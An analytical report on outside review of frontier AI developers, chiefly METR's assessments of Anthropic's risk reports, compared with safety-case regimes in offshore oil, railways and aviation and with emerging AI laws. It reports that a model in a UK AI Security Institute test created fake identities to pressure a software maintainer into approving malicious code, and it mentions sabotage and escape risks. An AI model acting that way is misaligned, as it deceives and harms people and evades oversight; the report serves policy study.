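Much of the criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked its staff how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the wording could affect the results. METR's own research had found that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument covered only whether AI could fully automate research, although AI might speed up research dangerously well before that point.

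METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the conclusion could not have agreed with it while also reporting that Anthropic's evidence was too weak. That matters for later models, because a weak method that leads to the right conclusion about a fairly safe model may lead to the same conclusion about a dangerous one.

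After Anthropic prepared changes to its Risk Report, METR reviewed the proposed changes in an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later one (METR, 2026). Both reviews accompanied changes to the text, but the changes to at least the first report did not satisfy METR. Opus 4.6 was already in use before either review appeared.

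### The November 2026 findings

The August 2026 risk report returned to the question of research speed, this time for stronger models. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research but put the increase below a factor of two.

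The private text, which METR could read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher. Anthropic also thought the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism that someone with only the public version could not have made.

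METR had by then examined the question for itself. Between 12 August and 29 October, a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. The team did not test Anthropic's unreleased models. Most of its members concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They roughly guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the increase.

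In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's conclusion therefore also rested on evidence that it could not publish. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up their own work. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had been unable to describe.

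Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. His reason for them is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help competitors do the same. METR was worried that such research was already moving fast. But Anthropic, which had a commercial interest, decided what to remove, and readers cannot judge whether it removed too much.

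METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. METR disagreed about the threshold, which it thought the models might plausibly have crossed already. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

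### What Anthropic did in response

In the week METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the findings appeared, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed from current ones. METR's assessment may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had been moving towards the same conclusion, and securities law gave it a separate reason to tell investors.

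METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company can have good reasons to keep such figures secret, but in this case the company being reviewed was able to call off an awkward part of the review.

The company has since promised outsiders more access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it to hosting embedded evaluators even if its competitors did not follow. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026), a Japanese news editor, reported that the team had six members, with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic would have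 no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally.

These commitments address the veto that Jurkovic and colleagues worked under. Anthropic can still redact, as it did heavily in November, and the commitments do not require it to follow an evaluator's advice.

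### Can METR afford to criticise Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. He also doubts METR's independence. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

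METR's conduct in November partly answers him. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an important threshold and told readers how much the company had redacted. It took no payment for the work, although it used Anthropic's models for free. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work.

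A reviewer can depend on a company for access as well as money, though. METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to AI developers, and Gyges is right that it could not force a company to restore that access. His conclusion goes too far if a "meaningful check" includes finding faults and contradicting the company in public, since METR has done both. But METR is plainly not a meaningful check if the term means preventing Anthropic from using or releasing a model.

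### Testing by a government adviser

The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models, often before their release, for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also tries to break the safeguards companies put on those abilities. The government created it without legal power to demand access to a model, attach conditions to a release or block it. Developers give it access voluntarily.

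The institute's advice has led to changes, at least by the companies' own accounts. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had strengthened the safeguards in response. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards because of an attack the institute found. As in METR's work on monitors, the institute had found specific faults that engineers could reproduce and fix. Readers learn less from these accounts about any findings the companies chose not to act on.

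The institute can also tell ministers and security agencies what it has learned, including things that would be dangerous to publish. Ministers might then warn companies that run essential services, or propose a law. A private evaluator has fewer ways to inform government. The institute's tests can also expose behaviour that a company did not expect. Anthropic disclosed that during one such test, its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

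If a developer received a worrying result the day before a launch, the institute could urge it to wait, but the developer could launch anyway. Testing a model is also not the same as reviewing the whole safety case. The institute might show that a model can help with an attack, or that it failed to do so in a given set of tests. But the institute would need access to the company itself to find out whether the company's monitors would catch the attack and whether its staff would respond in time.

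### Requiring an AI company to answer

The nuclear bodies and the AI reviewers all give advice, but the arrangements behind that advice differ considerably.

| Reviewer | What secures access | Who controls publication | Must the recipient reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Law | Reports are public by law, apart from classified material | NRC staff reply as a matter of practice |
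| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Law | The board, apart from classified material | Yes, publicly and normally within 45 days |
| DeepMind's outside reviewers | They used published documents | The reviewers | No |
| METR, in its November 2026 assessment | Anthropic's agreement | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer's agreement | The institute, within its agreements with developers | No |

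Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would bring embedded assessments closer to the safety board's procedure. Evaluators would work inside a company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but not because a finding was unfavourable. Evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. The company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, with a plan for doing so, and report on its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board of directors or another oversight body.

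An escalation procedure needs someone at the top who wants to hear bad news. At Anthropic, that could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in how the company is run. The trust already had the power to request an external review of the August risk report, but had not used it when Mowshowitz commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

After METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could usefully have published a reply that listed each criticism of its survey, said whether the company accepted it, and gave a date for any fix. Readers of the August report could then have checked whether the company had made the fixes on time, much as Congress could see that the Department of Energy was late with its plutonium. Without such a reply, they have to compare long documents and guess which changes came from the review.

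A duty to reply would help less with hidden evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers can develop such methods only if they can see and criticise the evidence. An accountant can keep a client's records confidential and still apply standards that outsiders know, whereas an AI evaluator who reports a judgement from secret data asks readers to trust both the data and a method that the field has not agreed on.

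In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions in METR's November assessment but preferred a redacted report to none. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. That would give people outside the company access to the evidence without revealing it to competitors, although few members of Congress could interpret it without help.

Companies could adopt all of the proposed terms voluntarily and later abandon them. When the Department of Energy restricted the safety board's access in 2018, the board could appeal to Congress, which had created it and could change the law. If an AI company ended an embedded assessment, the evaluators could publish what they already knew, as far as their contract allowed, but would have to write about the company's next model without inside access.

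## Have acceptance regimes made dangerous industries safer?

Acceptance by a regulator looks safer than advice, because a company can ignore an evaluator who can only advise, and the accident record partly supports this. Offshore work in Britain became much less deadly around the time HSE began accepting safety cases, and HSE's reviews led operators to fix hazards. But nobody has separated the effect of acceptance from everything else that changed after Piper Alpha. Regulators' approval also did not prevent the Montara blowout in 2009 or two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

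### Offshore deaths in Britain

| Period | Deaths | Average a year | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1987 | 78 | 7.8 | Offshore oil and gas |
| 1988 | 173 | – | Offshore oil and gas, including 167 deaths on Piper Alpha |
| 1988–89 to 1992–93 | 37 | 7.4 | All oil and gas extraction in Great Britain, leaving out Piper Alpha |
| 1993–94 to 1997–98 | 12 | 2.4 | All oil and gas extraction in Great Britain |
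| 2012–2021 | 4 | 0.4 | Offshore, leaving out helicopter flights |

The figures for 1978 to 1988 come from Hansard's *Energy Industries Fatalities* and Hansard (1991), those for the next ten years from Hansard (1999), and the most recent from HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022).

The fairest comparison is between the five years before the regime began in 1993 and the five years after, because one series covers both. Deaths fell by two-thirds. The earlier period includes a helicopter crash in 1991–92, but even the other four years averaged six deaths a year. Major injuries also fell, from 265 in the last three years before the regime to 145 in the first three years after. Most of that fall came by March 1994, more than 18 months before the deadline for HSE to accept the existing platforms' cases. Writing the cases or other changes in those years may have helped,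 but the final decision to accept the cases can hardly explain a fall that came so early.

The latest figures look better than they should because HSE does not count deaths on helicopter flights. According to the trade publication Oil and Gas Advancement, HSE counted eight offshore deaths in the ten years to 2014–15. Two helicopter crashes, in 2009 and 2013, killed another 20 people returning from North Sea installations. The workforce has also shrunk, from about 34,000 full-time equivalents in 2014–15 to about 22,000 in 2021.

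The regime's main purpose was to prevent another Piper Alpha. Britain has not had one, which is some evidence that the regime worked, but luck remains a possible explanation. The industry had one disaster on that scale in the 26 years after Britain began producing gas offshore in 1967, and none in the 33 years since. If the underlying rate had stayed at one in 26 years, the chance of 33 years without such a disaster would be e^(−33/26), or about 28%. The true chance is probably lower, since few platforms were operating in the early years.

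### Leaks of oil and gas

Leaks are much more common than disasters, and a leak that ignites can become one, so leak records should show more clearly whether the regime improved safety. But there is no baseline, because HSE's database of hydrocarbon releases starts on 1 October 1992 (Bruce 1995), only months before the regime took effect.

Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, analysed the releases from 1995 to 2011. After allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, they found that releases per installation fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They credit both the operators and the regulator for the fall. But when they added the oil price to the model, they could no longer distinguish the downward trend from chance.

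Their year-by-year estimates also make it harder to credit the regime with the fall in releases. From 1996 to 2004, releases stayed within about 8% of the 1995 level. The clear fall came between 2006 and 2010, when they were 26% to 42% below it. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which suggests a problem with that year's data.) HSE had finished accepting the existing platforms' cases by 1995, so acceptance alone does not explain a fall that started a decade later. The timing fits better with HSE's 2004 to 2007 inspection campaign on how well operators maintained safety-critical equipment.

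These estimates count small and large leaks equally, but the serious leaks started falling sooner. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2* (2003) reported substantial decreases in both of the more severe categories over the previous three years. Between 2012 and 2021, "major" releases fell from eight a year to one, and "significant" releases fell from 39 to 15. Production was also falling, though, and HSE's rate of releases for every million barrels produced per day was 67 in both years. Production is an imperfect measure, since an old platform can leak as easily as a new one while producing much less oil.

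Provisional figures in HSE's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) show no major releases in 2024 or 2025. HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) records the next one in February 2026, when half a tonne of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

Inspection results are less encouraging than the accident figures. In 2021, HSE's inspectors rated 26% of the topics they examined as poor or worse. By 2024 the share was 30%, according to HSE figures reported in *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025). HSE was still finding serious failures in isolation, the practice of sealing off equipment before anyone works on it (*Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk*, HSE, 2025). The Piper Alpha leak began when workers restarted a pump after maintenance, so operators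 with accepted safety cases are still getting a very similar task wrong.

### What else changed after Piper Alpha

The safety case was one of many changes. In 1989 the government required emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines and gave workers elected safety representatives. HSE took over from the Department of Energy as the offshore safety regulator in 1991, and new rules on fire, explosion and evacuation followed in 1995. Standards had levelled off by the mid-1990s, according to Energy Voice, and the industry then launched Step Change, a campaign to halve injuries within three years. Any of these changes could have saved lives, and most affected every platform at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of platforms outside the regime.

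HSE commissioned surveys of managers and workers while the first cases were still under assessment, and published the results in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The industry had spent or committed between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion in response to the disaster and Cullen's report, about half of it on the safety case rules. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the rules had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 named Cullen's report as the main influence, and they might have made the same changes without any requirement for acceptance.

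HSE also looked at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough numbers to estimate risk before and after the planned improvements. Expected deaths fell from four a year to 1.19, a cut of about 70%, and three old platforms accounted for most of the fall. These figures were operators' estimates of the effect of work they had promised, in documents they needed HSE to accept. The starting figure also looks high compared with the single death recorded across the whole industry in each of 1993–94 and 1994–95, though it may still be right, because an average of this kind includes rare disasters that kill many people at once.

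The best evidence for acceptance itself is the changes operators made in response to HSE's assessments. By the end of March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent it. As a result, operators installed or modified equipment, analysed hazards more rigorously and improved the fire protection of escape routes. HSE thought that knowing assessors would probe a case might have affected operators as much as the assessment itself. There is no figure for how many accidents either effect prevented.

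Woolfson, an academic critic of the regime, wrote in *Times Higher Education* that death and serious injury rates had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha, and that there was evidence of companies "massaging" their injury statistics. The figures given to Parliament do show an improvement. Under-reporting could have exaggerated the fall in injuries, but deaths would have been much harder to hide.

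### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, doubts that safety cases help at all. Her argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) has become the standard criticism of them. Part of it concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a ventilation damper will close in a fire will look for tests in which it closed, but the same engineer, asked how the damper could fail, may find corrosion or a lost power supply.

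The bias may spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae describes Leveson as thinking that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should be their adversary.

She also warns of a "paperwork culture", in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. Her example in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* is the Nimrod. The British offshore industry shows some signs of the same problem. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, Thompson and Taylor (2018) complained that cases had grown to 800 pages or more, too long to be useful to the people on the platform. Operators had to cover windows, lavatories and room temperatures in a document about major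 accidents. Thompson and Taylor, who are safety consultants, still wanted to keep the regime. In HSE's 1995 survey, more than one worker in five thought that HSE wrote the safety cases.

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore safety at HSE and then led the design of Australia's offshore safety regulator, replied most directly. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he objected to Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. She gave no source, and he found nothing in the North Sea figures to support it. He took confirmation bias more seriously, but argued that a regulator's rigorous challenge is the remedy and that she had overlooked it. He was defending a system he had helped to build, although the 588 issues that HSE's assessors raised support his argument to some extent. A regulator that generally assumes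 the operator's information is correct, as NOPSEMA does, can challenge the reasoning more easily than the facts.

Leveson preferred a comparison with the US Navy's nuclear submarines, which follow strict prescribed rules. Wilkinson answered that one organisation runs that fleet and it contains only a few types of vessel, whereas many companies run offshore installations and even similar-looking platforms differ. This is probably the central disagreement. Prescribed rules work well when engineers know what makes a system safe and the next system will resemble the last. According to another message in the *NYTimes* discussion, Leveson also thought that strong prescription reduces the effort of review, since checking compliance with a rule takes less judgement than assessing an argument.

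Her critics mostly agree with her that evidence is lacking. Wilkinson accepted that there were few rigorous studies, and pointed to a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the claim that writing a safety case improves how companies identify and control hazards, since some had never before examined their operations so systematically. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who themselves research safety cases at the University of York, called the evidence for the value of safety cases poor and warned that the field risked "a crisis of legitimacy". They considered confirmation bias a credible concern, but rejected the complaint that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They argued that, because hardly any safety method has solid proof, researchers should ask whether a safety case regime works better than the alternatives, and in what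 circumstances.

### Three systems on British railways

British railways changed their system twice in 12 years. When the government broke up and privatised British Rail in the mid-1990s, one company, Railtrack, took over the track and many others took over the trains. Each train operator had to write a safety case, and Railtrack decided whether to accept it. HSE accepted Railtrack's own case. It made some sense for Railtrack to judge the operators' cases, because it knew the network and had to coordinate everyone who used it.

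Railtrack also earned its income from the operators whose cases it judged, and many hazards involved both Railtrack and the operators. On 5 October 1999, a newly qualified driver for Thames Trains passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit an express train. The crash killed 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The operator was responsible for training the driver, and Railtrack was responsible for the signal, which drivers found hard to see. Railtrack was badly suited to expose a danger that came partly from its own equipment. New regulations at the end of 2000 therefore made HSE responsible for accepting the train operators' cases.

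The safety case itself disappeared in 2006, for a different reason. A European directive required member states to use a common system of safety certificates, to make it easier for train companies to work across borders. In Britain, the rail regulator took over from HSE that year, and operators had to show it that they had an adequate system for managing safety. They still had to assess their risks and could not run trains without a certificate from the regulator, but they no longer had to submit a full safety case.

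Railways continued to get safer. One passenger died when a train derailed at Grayrigg in February 2007, and no other passenger died in a main-line derailment or collision until August 2020. Much of the improvement came from automatic brakes for trains that pass red signals, which the industry had fitted across the network by the end of 2003, and from the withdrawal of older carriages that crumpled easily. The accident record contains no sign that dropping the safety case made railways more dangerous. It also can't show whether moving acceptance from Railtrack to HSE saved lives, because fatal crashes were too rare and the new brakes arrived too soon afterwards. The argument for that move is that Railtrack had a conflict of interest.

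### The well that the Montara safety case did not cover

A well at the Montara field in the Timor Sea leaked oil and gas from 21 August to 3 November 2009, according to the Australian Government's *Montara Commission of Inquiry*. The drilling rig above the well had an accepted safety case. The evacuation arrangements that the case covered worked, and all 69 people on board escaped unhurt.

The fault lay in the well, where the cement at the bottom had not sealed properly and the operator, PTTEP Australasia, had installed only one of two planned pressure caps. It then removed that cap, leaving no tested barrier between the reservoir and the surface. NOPSA, the national safety regulator of the time, explained in its talk *Offshore Petroleum Safety* that its remit had covered facilities such as platforms and rigs, and had only recently been extended to the integrity of wells. At the time of the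 blowout, the Northern Territory's resources department approved work on wells. The commission of inquiry found that the department's undemanding approach gave it little chance of discovering the operator's poor practices.

Australia's energy minister, presenting the commission's report, said that the accident was preventable and that both the operator and the Northern Territory regulator had failed to follow the rules, as Scoop reported. He still described the regime as good and effective. The government nevertheless expanded NOPSA into NOPSEMA and made it responsible for workers' safety, wells and the environment together (Australian Government, 2022). Before that, the law had divided one hazard between two regulators, and NOPSA, which accepted safety cases, did not regulate the part that failed. Montara is therefore not good evidence that NOPSA's assessors overlooked a flaw in a safety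 case.

### Deepwater Horizon and the British model

Eight months after the Montara blowout began, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The United States relied mainly on detailed rules and inspections. Hopkins's *Explaining "Safety Case"* reports that the presidential commission investigating the accident heard evidence about Britain and Norway and strongly recommended an approach similar to the North Sea safety case. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, said that the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times that of the North Sea (Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*). The two regions also differed in their companies, equipment, workforces and regulators, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the safety case from this comparison.

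Britain had about one inspector for every three offshore installations and the United States one for every 56, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010), though many Gulf installations were small structures with no permanent crew. At the time of Piper Alpha, Britain had only one full-time field inspector for every 27 installations, according to figures Dobson gave Parliament. The British counts may not include the same kinds of staff, but operators there apparently got many more inspectors along with the new safety cases.

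Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed importing the British system, which she regarded as a form of self-regulation. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor 2011) describes safety cases as plans that typically run to several hundred pages. An agency that lacks the staff to inspect platforms is unlikely to have engineers free to read them critically. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation*, she argued that the United States could do better if Congress gave regulators adequate money and stronger authority and placed them in an agency committed to enforcement.

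She also objected to the secrecy of British safety cases, which the public cannot read, and to accepting a calculated number of deaths. She would have required companies to install the best available "failsafe" technology and train workers to use it, according to the workplace safety magazine Hazards. Her alternative would also need inspectors, but checking whether a required device is present and working is quicker than judging whether an operator's argument holds.

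Wilkinson's defence of safety cases relies on much the same premise. He considered an effective regulator essential, and thought Australian and British regulators had better staff, status and pay than American ones, at least in the past. The disagreement is largely over whether to build an effective regulator before adopting safety cases, or to adopt them first and expect the regulator to improve. Cost was another obstacle, because American agencies must normally show that a new rule's benefits justify its costs. Hopkins argued that offshore safety cases could pass that test.

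The United States adopted weaker new rules, which required companies to run safety and environmental management systems. *The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) describes these as imitating many principles of the North Sea regimes. Companies have to identify hazards, manage changes and have the system audited, but they do not need the regulator to accept a safety case before they operate. Experience under the American rules therefore cannot show what acceptance would have achieved there.

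### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. Certification has the same legal force as acceptance of a safety case, although the manufacturer has to show that the design complies with detailed rules rather than make a safety case. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

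In both crashes, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing also let the software move the tail about four times as far per activation, and at lower speeds.

The FAA had never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorised some Boeing employees, whom Boeing still paid and promoted, to make findings on its behalf. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.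 In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots would need.

Delegation does not always end this way. In the 2014 mailing-list discussion, Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked why, if confirmation bias was such a serious problem, it did not badly affect the engineers who make findings for the FAA. The question was fair, because airliners certified under this system had an excellent safety record. Part of the answer is that delegated findings can be reliable for familiar components such as seats and tyres, where the rules are clear and errors are easy to spot. But MCAS, on the 737 MAX, was an unusual feature whose safety depended on a disputable assumption about human behaviour, and the people best placed to dispute that assumption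 worked for the company that had made it.

Offshore regulators also depend heavily on what the operator tells them, but their own staff judge whether the argument is good enough. For parts of the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated that judgement to Boeing too. A law passed in December 2020 limits that delegation. The FAA may no longer delegate findings on a new critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond, and manufacturers may not interfere with employees who act for the regulator. To use those powers well, the FAA needs engineers who understand flight-control software, and it has to compete with companies like Boeing to hire them.

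## What do governments now require before a frontier model is released?

Unlike a new type of airliner, a frontier AI model does not need a regulator's acceptance before release in the European Union, the United States or Britain. China comes closest to requiring it, but its review concentrates on public chatbots' answers. The European Commission can still restrict a model. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their safety plans, and Illinois will add a yearly audit from 2028. The US federal government and the British government rely on developers' cooperation, though legislators and officials in both countries proposed stronger powers in autumn 2026.

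### China: registration before a public launch

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators have read that condition broadly enough to cover general-purpose chatbots. In practice, the company submits its assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which may test the service itself. The company can launch the service once the regulator has registered it.

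The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee explains how to do it. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including forbidden political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Assessors ask the model a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

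This works much like acceptance, because a company cannot lawfully launch a covered service after an unfavourable result. But the company only has to pass a prescribed set of tests, not argue that its model is safe. A 90% pass rate may be a reasonable standard for offensive answers, but it would be a poor one for help with a biological weapon, where a single usable answer might be enough. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so a dangerous model could run inside a company without registration.

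### The European Union: a power to restrict, with no approval first

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission the power to object to general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

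The Commission can start by demanding documents. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model. The office may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a risk. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

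The Act describes these measures as requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the fine.

A developer can release a model without waiting for any of this. The FDA has 30 days to object to a drug trial before it can start, but the Act gives the Commission no such period. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's powers are therefore easiest to use after a model is released. If the Commission then orders a restriction, the developer is legally required to comply.

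### What the EU's Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. A developer that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies.

For each model with systemic risk, a signatory writes a report that resembles a safety case. It has to justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, although in some circumstances the signatory can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The office may therefore have no time to read the argument before the public starts using the model. A signatory must normally update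 the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

The code also asks signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test the model, in addition to the company's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

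Under the code, an outside evaluator cannot veto a release. The developer should release a model only if it has itself judged the systemic risks acceptable, so an unfavourable evaluation is evidence that the developer must weigh and pass on to the AI Office with its report. The evaluation is therefore an opinion that others rely on, first the developer and then possibly the Commission.

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally require companies to assess and disclose their risks. That is a fair description of the reports, but neither state law contains anything like the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn.

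### California and New York: keeping a published promise

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only particular dangers count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

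By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part, though the developer does not have to use any. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. These summaries give officials some information about unreleased models but no power over them.

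California does not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company's promise not to release a model above a certain danger level therefore has some legal force. But the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a model exceeded the company's threshold, the company could raise the threshold, release the model and explain the change up to a month later.

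New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have argued in court that the developer should never have released the model, even if the developer had followed its own plan. This would not have been regulator acceptance, because no official had to approve a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing amendments with legislators, and the amended act has the same core structure as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

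### The annual audit in Illinois

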